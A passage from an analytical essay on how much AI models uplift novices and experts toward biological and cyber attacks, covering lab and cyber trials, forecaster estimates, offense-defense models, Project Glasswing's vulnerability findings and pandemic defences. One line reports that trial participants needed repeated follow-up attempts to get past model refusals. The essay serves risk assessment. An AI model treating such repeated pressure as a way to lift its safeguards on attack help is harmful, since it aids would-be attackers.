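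Jia and colleagues at SecureBio think people rely on this barrier too much. They sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and learning to spot common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, can take years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, and that grouping those skills with expert judgement makes the barrier look higher than it is.

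American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year, including some still at school, enter a competition to engineer living things. These numbers show that basic biology skills are common. They are weaker evidence that people can learn those skills alone, since most of these students had teachers and teammates.

The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point, and it partly supports both sides. More than half of the volunteers without AI learned to grow cells from websites and videos, although this is a standard example of a task that people are supposed to learn from a mentor. But hardly any of them could do all three core tasks. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks also failed, even though a trained biologist led them. So basic skills are probably a weak barrier on their own, but putting a whole project together is still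 hard.

AI is still weak at some of the judgement that this requires. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. A person who knew enough to give such hints would get much more out of the agents than a novice would.

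### Wrong advice from the older models

Some people took the Active Site result as proof that tacit knowledge protects against novices, while others thought the 2025 models weren't good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that supports the second view more than the original paper did. They read the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models, concentrating on DNA assembly, the only task that the AI group completed less often than the internet group.

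Before doing any work by hand, the volunteers had to choose the right materials and method, which a good AI model should be able to do from the information they had. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those, 12 finished the task, a success rate of 41%. The original analysis had put the rate at 21% because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and later used those. The lower rate made it look as though most had failed at the hands-on work.

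If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been better at the practical work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, bad advice seems to have been a large part of the problem, and better models can fix that even if people get no better at the practical work.

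Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several important mistakes that the older models made, and that they handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often don't know what to ask or which details to include. Hong and colleagues had noted that the models often recommended the wrong materials and that novices might not recognise bad answers. The reanalysis makes it more likely that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but it doesn't show how much more, because nobody tested the newer models' advice in the laboratory.

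### Cyberattacks by novices and technical people

Cybersecurity is a useful comparison because the work happens entirely on a computer and requires no laboratory skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run at RAND for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, each with a series of stages to complete.

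Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. AI raised the completion rate for the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most estimates were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that novices gain more. If they do, it may be because technical people already know much of what AI can tell them.

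AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gave people the basic skills, and perhaps the motivation, to keep going. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical people. But these figures cover only people who finished, and the novices who finished with AI may have differed from those who finished without it.

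The result is similar to the laboratory trial's, with more progress at the start but no clear gain in finishing the hardest projects. This suggests that a lack of practical laboratory skill isn't the only reason for modest uplift, since long projects are hard for novices even when all the work is digital. However, the models' safeguards also hindered people in this trial. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of them needed at least three follow-up attempts.

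The models have improved a lot since the trial. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 model was far better than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 at exploiting software flaws. The trial's failure rates on the harder attacks are therefore a poor guide to what people could do with AI at the end of 2026.

### Trials with 2026 models

There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. In a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, one of the Active Site trial's co-authors explains why such evidence arrives late. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing some leading biology tests for AI, but it took four people more than a year of work. Four new leading models came out while it was running. He proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release.

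Anthropic has run smaller trials of written work. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a document that describes the model's testing) covers one trial in which people used the model to write virology instructions and another in which people used it to plan a biological catastrophe. *Section 2*, a summary of the card, reports that nobody produced a complete set of virology instructions with Mythos Preview, and that the instructions contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In the planning trial, judges found no plan that was both much better because of the model and likely to succeed.

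The fall from 6.6 to 4.3 failures may overstate the progress, because Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, a point lower than the newer Opus 4.6. Either Opus 4.6 really was worse at this, or results from small trials vary by about a point by chance. Fewer failures also may not change the danger much, since one critical failure is enough to ruin the work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design, in which all participants had AI and were randomly assigned a model. The task was to make a piece of AI training software run faster, which is not a dangerous skill. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold gain in speed. This design shows how much one generation of models adds to the last. It may also be more realistic than a comparison with a group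 that has no AI, as AI becomes part of ordinary internet use. But a series of such trials could make each step look small even if the total gain since 2025 were very large.

### Experts and teams

There are many more novices than experts, but experts start much closer to success, so uplift to either group matters. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, and an expert's from 20% to 30%. The novice becomes five times as likely to succeed, but the expert's gain is 250 times as large in absolute terms. With these invented figures, novices would add more danger only if more than 250 of them tried for every expert who did.

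The evidence on who gains more from AI assistance is mixed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The RAND trial offers weak evidence of the opposite for cyberattacks. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience of biology changed AI's effect on volunteers' ability to grow cells, but nearly all of the volunteers had very little experience.

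Both patterns could be real. AI may help novices most on easy tasks, which experts can do already, and help experts most on hard tasks, where novices can't tell good advice from bad. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that AI agents can "raise the ceiling" for experts by letting them test and improve far more designs. A trial that tests people on a well-known procedure would miss this kind of uplift.

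In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with less certainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, it had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic based these judgements on several kinds of test, but no trial has measured the effects directly.

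MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, says Anthropic's question is now whether its models can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. It calls for Anthropic to run larger tests with human participants and to let third parties make their own risk assessments.

Such trials are harder to run. METR notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure, and that dangerous research needs closer supervision. Experts also vary widely in what they can do without help. A commenter on *LLMs Didn’t Help Novices Build Viruses*, a response to the Active Site trial, suggests that randomly assigning about 100 experts would probably solve that problem. In a trial of teams, each team counts as one result, so 100 teams of five would require 500 experts.

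### From uplift to the chance of an outbreak

None of these trials measures the probability of a catastrophe. To connect trial results to that probability, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for estimates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the Active Site results were known.

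Most forecasters expected much more success. Their median forecast was that 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists were the least accurate, with 30% and 40%, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work is for beginners. But only 17 virologists gave forecasts, and a single trial is a limited test of forecasting accuracy.

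The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

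Parry and colleagues then asked how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found more uplift. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group, and to 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. The estimated risk therefore roughly doubled when the AI group's success rate was five times the internet group's, and roughly quadrupled when it was ten times as high.

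These three answers lie close to a straight line. Each extra percentage point of success adds a little over 0.02 percentage points of risk, and the line still gives a risk of about 0.2% at a success rate of zero. So the forecasters seem to think most of the present risk comes from things that novices' laboratory skills don't affect, such as accidents and people who are already capable. That would explain why they expect the risk to grow much more slowly than the uplift. It also means that a trial of novices provides little evidence about most of the risk they have in mind.

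The conversion is only as reliable as the forecasters' judgement. They were badly wrong about a trial due to finish within months, and nobody can yet check their estimates for 2028. The direction and rough size of the change are probably the useful part, since people who disagree about the starting risk can still agree that a given result should double their estimate.

The median forecast was that only 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. But the forecasters made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues found how many volunteers had failed because they used the wrong materials or method. The newer models are much less likely to recommend the wrong ones.

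## When enhancement helps defenders more than attackers

Uplift trials measure how much an AI assistant improves an attacker's skills, but not the skills of the people who would stop the attack, so even a large uplift wouldn't show that the world had become more dangerous. A broad enhancement would also make doctors, detectives and software engineers more capable, and they far outnumber would-be mass killers.

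Harris calls cognitive enhancement humanity's "best prospect of self-defence" because it helps against almost any threat, including unforeseen ones. Moral enhancement would do nothing about asteroids, new diseases or incompetence, which he thinks are at least as likely as malice to cause a disaster. Persson and Savulescu had warned that genetic engineering could produce a strain of smallpox that kills most of humanity, and Harris replied that enhanced scientists might make a vaccine in time. But enhancement would also speed up work on the virus, and Harris doesn't show which would come first.

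According to *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas, 2015), the philosopher Allen Buchanan expects biological enhancement to raise productivity. Like education and information technology, it would let people produce more of what they value from the same resources. People who are not enhanced would gain too, through lower prices, faster science and better responses to pandemics and climate change. Douglas thinks these benefits could outweigh the harms, but he counts deliberate misuse among the harms.

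Douglas also considers whether the precautionary principle could settle the matter without weighing risks against benefits. A strong version of the principle forbids every policy that carries a serious risk, whatever its benefits. But holding enhancement back is risky as well, since people might then fail to deal with climate change in time, so the principle would forbid both options. He also doesn't think that history makes enhancement look obviously bad. Schools, telephones and computers all raise people's abilities, and few people would say that they have clearly done more harm than good. That record is decent evidence about everyday harms and benefits but much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a technology could do good every year for a century before somebody used it to kill a billion people.

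### Threats that don't fight back

The case for enhancement is simplest for natural disasters, because enhancement can improve our defenses without making the disasters more dangerous. The value of this protection depends on how likely the disasters are. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. Even perfect protection from such asteroids would offset an increase of only one in a million in the chance per century of an equally destructive attack.

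Natural disease is a far bigger danger. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. If a pandemic on that scale has a 1% chance of starting in any year, an enhancement that halved this chance would offset an added 0.5-percentage-point yearly chance of an equally deadly attack. Much of what protects people from natural diseases would also protect them from engineered ones.

### A condition for lower risk

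Human attackers do get cleverer. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt would work if nobody interfered, times the share of working attacks that get past defences. Suppose enhancement multiplies attempts by m (not the m of the earlier formula) and success per attempt by s, and cuts the share that gets past defences by a factor f. It then multiplies the risk by

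m × s / f,

so the risk falls only if f is greater than m × s.

With m = 2 and s = 3, f has to be more than 6 for enhancement to reduce the expected number of successful attacks. Suppose that without enhancement there would be 100 attempts in a century, 1% of them would work if nobody interfered, and defences would let 20% of those through. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.2. With enhancement, there are 200 attempts, of which 3% would work if nobody interfered. If f = 4, defences let 5% of those through and the expected number rises to 0.3. If f = 10, they let 2% through and it falls to 0.12.

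If more people start trying to cause harm, equal gains for attackers and defenders won't keep the risk from rising, because s and f cancel out but the risk is still multiplied by m. The gains also might not cancel. *The dual use gap*, a forum post about AI and cybersecurity, argues that defenders benefit only if they have access to the tools, the right people and enough time to respond. Where they lack any of these, f will be smaller than the power of the tools suggests.

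But m could be less than 1 if better defences persuade people that an attack isn't worth trying. If attempts halved while s stayed at 3, f would only have to exceed 1.5. Such deterrence is more plausible for criminals who want money than for people who don't mind dying.

Gains in defence can compound just as gains in attack do. In the earlier five-step project, broad enhancement doubled the chance of success at every step, which made the whole project 32 times as likely to succeed. Suppose that an attack also has to get past five independent layers of defence, such as police work, border checks and medical care, and that each layer lets half of all attacks through. About 3% get past all five. If enhancement halves the share that each layer lets through, the overall share falls to about 0.1%, so f is also 32 and the two gains cancel. Real layers are unlikely to be fully independent, though,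 since an attack unusual enough to get past one agency may well get past the next.

The average can also hide a weak point. Suppose there are ten methods of attack, equally popular and equally hard to stop, and enhancement makes f = 10 for nine of them but leaves f = 1 for the tenth. Overall, f is then only about 5.3, so with m × s = 6 the risk rises by 14%. If attackers notice and all switch to the tenth method, the risk rises sixfold. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, another forum post, likewise argues that spreading AI widely for defence fails if there is even one cheap technology that could destroy humanity and that nobody can reliably defend against.

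Strengthening one defence can make another attack more attractive. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* describes a hypothetical country that builds impenetrable walls along its borders. A neighbour has a contagious biological weapon but has never used it for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls make that spread less likely, so they protect the country from invasion but give the neighbour less reason not to use the weapon. A group that wanted to kill everyone would never have had this fear, so the example applies mainly to states.

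### When numbers help the defenders

Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, by David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, disputes the idea that if everyone has advanced AI, the law-abiding majority can cancel out the malicious minority. Wroe attributes this idea to the op-ed he is responding to, in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Wroe compares it to giving everybody guns so that the good people can outshoot the bad ones, and doubts that 8.3 billion people would reach a stable balance, at least without a very damaging period of cyberattacks first.

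The balance between attackers and defenders may differ from one field to another, so Wroe is too quick to infer from Zuckerberg's exception for biological threats that the strategy is unreliable for other threats too. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Corsi, Kilian and Mallah point out that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, though they think attackers often have a natural advantage because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe similarly found that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, but warned against assuming the same about publishing AI research.

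Whether defenders benefit from being numerous depends largely on how many of them have to succeed, and sometimes one is enough. Suppose 100 people come across signs of a plot, and each has a 2% chance of recognising them and calling the police. The chance that nobody does is 13%. If enhancement doubles each person's chance to 4%, the chance that nobody calls falls to 1.7%, which gives an f of about 8. The same applies to research when one team's discovery can protect everybody.

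In other cases every defender has to succeed. Suppose 1,000 laboratories hold a dangerous virus, each has a 1% chance of being insecure, and an attacker can find any that are. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If enhancement makes each laboratory ten times less likely to be insecure, the chance that at least one is insecure is still 63%, so f is only 1.6. Having more well-meaning people makes things worse here, because each extra laboratory is another place to break into.

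### What happens as both sides keep improving

The gain to defenders also depends on how good both sides already are. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and the search for software flaws, and finds in both cases that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A small defending army can't guard a whole border, so the attacker gathers its forces and breaks through where the line is thin. As both armies grow, the attacker can at first send more soldiers through the gaps, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold the entire line. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built before the Second World War but did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany invaded through Belgium. If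 both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

In the software model, attackers benefit from flaws that they know about and defenders don't. If a system has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, the expected number that only attackers know is

A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q. The formula becomes 100 × q × (1 − q). When q is 0.1, attackers find 10 flaws and defenders know about one of them, which leaves 9 that only attackers know about. When q is 0.5, attackers find 50 and defenders know about 25 of them, which leaves 25. When q is 0.9, attackers find 90 and defenders know about 81 of them, which leaves 9.

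An enhancement that raised both sides' chance of finding a given flaw from 0.1 to 0.5 would nearly triple the number of flaws that only attackers know, while one that raised it from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut that number by almost two thirds. Each side's effort also matters. If attackers find 10% of flaws and defenders find 90%, only 1% of flaws are known to attackers alone.

Some of the model's simplifying assumptions favour the attackers. One is that the two sides find flaws independently, but if both use similar tools they will tend to find the same flaws. If defenders knew about 80% of the attackers' 50 flaws instead of half, the attackers would have 10 left instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools might have this effect.

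Other assumptions favour the defenders. No new flaws appear in the model, although programmers add them all the time and an enhancement that helped people write software faster might lead them to add more. In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once defenders know about it. In reality, attackers can use the flaw until somebody writes a repair and users install it. The table compares instant repair with a case where defenders repair only half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them.

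| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws attackers find | Usable by attackers if repair is instant | Usable if defenders repair half in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 50 |

The number of usable flaws stops rising and begins to fall only if defenders repair in time more than half of the flaws they find. If they repair fewer, any enhancement that makes both sides better at finding flaws helps the attackers, however good the defenders get at finding them.

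Even the count of flaws can be misleading if an attacker needs only one. With instant repair and q at 0.9, the 9 remaining flaws make it almost certain that attackers have at least one. At 0.99, the chance is still 63%, and it falls to about 10% only when each side finds 99.9% of all flaws. Being on the defenders' side of the peak therefore helps when harm grows with the number of flaws, as it does with ordinary cybercrime, but helps little when a single flaw could lead to catastrophe.

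Not every contest reaches the stage that favours defenders. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, one will if it meets four conditions:

- A defender who fully covers a given point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, there are gaps for the attacker to exploit.
- The attack as a whole works if it works at any one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

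Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its missile, on average 2 of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors, and 20 of 100 get past 100. A defender could in theory fill the sky with interceptors, but they would get in one another's way. Adding more missiles and interceptors therefore keeps helping the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left biological attacks and terrorism to later work. For biological attacks, the second condition again seems the hardest to meet. A vaccine against one virus doesn't protect against others, so defenders could cover every point only with measures that work against many diseases.

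### Which processes speed up most

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on amplifying human intelligence, has written one essay on why doing so would reduce the risk that advanced AI kills everyone and another on why it might increase that risk. Much of the reasoning also applies to misuse.

The first essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), includes an argument that philosophers call a reversal test. Making people less intelligent would presumably not reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the safest, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. The first premise is doubtful for misuse, because in the earlier threshold calculation, lowering everyone's ability by one standard deviation would cut the number of people able to cause a catastrophe from 253,000 to 2,300, although it would also leave fewer people able to prevent one.

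Benson-Tilsen also argues that societies usually rely on a large moral majority to restrain the few people who break the rules, and that an enhancement available to everyone strengthens that majority. If only a few people had the enhancement, they could use it to escape control. This argument supports wide access only where the majority's extra ability helps it restrain rule-breakers, as when many people might notice a plot.

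Another argument, from Benson-Tilsen, is that extra intelligence helps good projects more than bad ones because good outcomes need more ideas. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Many good projects also allow only one try, so people have to think them through first, whereas someone who just wants a big effect can often keep trying.

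Like Benson-Tilsen, Persson and Savulescu start from the idea that it is easier to do harm than good, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Which conclusion follows depends on what limits the attackers. If they already understand everything they need, more intelligence helps them little and helps defenders a lot. But a catastrophic attack may be hard enough that many would-be attackers still lack the understanding, as Aum Shinrikyo's leaders did. Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore stronger for crude attacks than for the sophisticated ones that could kill millions.

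The second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, proposes judging any enhancement by which processes it speeds up, which it slows down, and whether the overall change is good. Benson-Tilsen's main worry is that intelligence speeds up research more than regulation. Progress in research often depends on someone having a difficult idea, while regulation more often takes time because people have to explain the danger, politicians have to find time for it, and the public has to get used to the problem, all while lobbyists oppose it.

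For example, suppose an attacker needs 20 months of thinking and 4 months of waiting for deliveries, while a government needs 4 months of thinking and 20 months of hearings and negotiations to pass a law that would stop the attack. Both take two years. If an enhancement doubles the speed of thinking, the attacker takes 14 months and the government takes 22. The attack now comes eight months before the law, even though both sides have the same enhancement and nobody has become more malicious.

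Benson-Tilsen calls the result "regulatory escape", and expects it to happen fairly suddenly once the people doing something dangerous can outpace those trying to control them. The essay's examples are tax evasion and media piracy. Enhanced people might also be harder to control because police, teachers and friends would be worse at noticing when they were lying or making a mistake. One answer to the reversal test is therefore that the present level of intelligence may be relatively safe because laws and institutions have adapted to it, and a fast change could upset them. If so, a gain spread over several generations would be safer than the same gain in five years.

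Benson-Tilsen does not endorse all of these objections but says some give real pause. In the first essay, Benson-Tilsen still expected amplification to reduce the risk overall and planned to keep working on it.

The test gives a somewhat different answer for AI assistants, because they can do routine work as well as thinking. They could help a regulator read thousands of public comments, draft rules and check whether companies follow them. If AI also halved the imagined government's 20 months of procedure, the law would take 12 months and come before the attack at 14 months. The government would have to cut procedure to less than 12 months to finish before the attacker. AI could probably halve the time spent on paperwork, but much of the rest is time politicians spend negotiating and making up their minds.

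## Defence against cyberattacks and pandemics in practice

Software engineers and virologists both study weaknesses that an attacker could use. In both fields, a discovery protects people only after someone has turned it into a patch, a vaccine or equipment and delivered it to them. AI has greatly sped up discovery since 2025, but has helped much less with development and delivery.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

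Users are safe from a software flaw only after several steps. Someone finds the flaw, checks that it is real and reports it privately to the people who maintain the program. The maintainers then write a repair, called a patch, and users install it. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for up to 90 days to give the maintainers time to write the patch.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). The project aimed to use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, to find flaws in the world's most important software before attackers did. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

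Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

By 2 November, the model had flagged 37,966 possible flaws of all severities. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. The reviewers had checked 5,008 by 26 August, so they were checking about 20 a day. At that rate, the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years.

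In October, Anthropic began offering a free scanner that sends its findings straight to maintainers who sign up. This avoids the queue, but the maintainers have to check the findings themselves. The security company VulnCheck says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

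It is unclear how many of the open-source flaws now have patches. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 as fixed on 2 November, only 15 more than on 8 September. The ledger probably misses some repairs, because maintainers sometimes patch flaws without announcing it. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws, so even by this higher count about seven in eight had no confirmed patch.

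The ledger's 217 can't be the total for the whole project, because Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in one version of Firefox. Poireault (2026) mistakenly treated it as the total in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Organisations that repair their own code fix flaws much faster than volunteers who receive reports from outside. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws.

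Some security experts doubt that Project Glasswing has achieved much. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. This is weak evidence that the others were harmless, because the project aimed to deal with flaws before attackers could use them. Anthropic (2026) itself wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

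Secrecy also protects less well than it did. The ledger listed 2 duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws. In the flaw-finding model described earlier, this overlap favours defenders only if they repair what they find. From January 2027, Anthropic will keep serious flaws secret for 30 days instead of 90, because it thinks others will probably find them within 90 days (Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026)). It accepts that the software behind critical infrastructure can't always be repaired that quickly, and says it will agree a separate timetable in those cases.

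### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Attackers need to find a flaw and then exploit it by turning it into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at the public evidence on each skill separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

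Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, because there was no good test of that skill. In May, the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above its 2025 level. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) put the June figure at about 1,300, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's models, so organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

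Being able to exploit software flaws helps defenders too. A model that can build a working attack can show that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises relatively few false alarms. That saves reviewers time, but defenders still have to write the patch and get users to install it, whereas an attacker with a working exploit can use it at once.

Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose users take up to 30 days to install a patch, and attackers need 20 days to work out an attack from it. The slowest users are then exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, those users are exposed for 28 days. Even if AI also helps users halve their installation time to at most 15 days, the slowest are exposed for 13 days, 3 more than without AI.

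### The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026

In early November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that vendors were finding far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

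The two statements are compatible because the attackers mostly used old weaknesses. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to the NCSC, AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses was new. The NCSC said good standard security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools were easy to detect, although later ones may be stealthier.

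American agencies described something similar. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The targets were federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against critical infrastructure organisations worldwide since at least October.

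The harm that the British and American agencies describe is mostly break-ins and stolen data. Their reports are evidence that easier attacks lead to more attempts, but they provide little evidence about the chance of an attack that kills many people. They also suggest that most of the victims needed the staff, time and money to follow existing advice, and didn't need new discoveries. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of buying "tech on the cheap".

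The judgement that attackers are doing nothing new may not hold for long. On 1 December, the NCSC asked all organisations to reassess their risk (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest simulated attack that the UK AI Security Institute has built, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. Most people in the RAND trial, using 2025 models, had failed at much easier simulated attacks. The NCSC now advises organisations to install patches within hours.

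Defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, spot intruders and respond to attacks, as AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes. But David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on AI to defend a network by itself. A defensive system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers does serious damage, while an attacker loses little when a tool makes a mistake.

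### The layers of pandemic defence

Screening synthetic DNA orders might stop some attackers before they obtain a virus. Once a disease is spreading, people depend on several layers of defence, none of which is enough alone.

**Detection.** Laboratories can look for unknown viruses by reading the genetic material in sewage or patients' swabs. A thorough search can cost thousands of dollars per sample and take days, mainly for transport and laboratory work. If infections double every three days, a warning one week earlier arrives when there are only a fifth as many infections. AI can help to sort through the data. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model called METAGENE-1 on about 1.5 trillion letters of genetic sequence from wastewater, and it recognised sequences from human pathogens better than earlier models did. But people still have to collect the samples, and a government has to act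 on the warning.

**Protective equipment.** A good mask works against any airborne virus, including one that nobody has identified. Disposable N95 masks cost about a dollar each. In early 2020, the American national stockpile held about 12 million, while officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year. The manufacturer 3M doubled its worldwide output to nearly 100 million a month in about two months, but at that rate it would still have needed almost three years to make 3.5 billion. Reusable masks cost tens of dollars and last much longer, so governments could buy them in advance. Masks ran short because there were too few factories and stockpiles, and AI has done little to increase either.

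**Air cleaning.** Filters and ultraviolet lamps protect everyone in a room, including people who won't wear a mask. If ventilation replaces the air in a room twice an hour and nothing else removes the virus, adding filters that clean another four roomfuls an hour would cut the amount of virus in the air by two thirds. A portable filter costs around $200. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so putting ten filters in each would cost about $12 billion, plus electricity and replacement parts. Engineers already know how to do this, so most of the work is buying, installing and maintaining the equipment. It has to be installed before an outbreak to be of much use in the first weeks.

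**Vaccines.** Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine was among the fastest that anyone has ever developed. It took 342 days from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation in the United States:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the published genome to a final design | 2 |
| From the design to the first dose in a volunteer | 63 |
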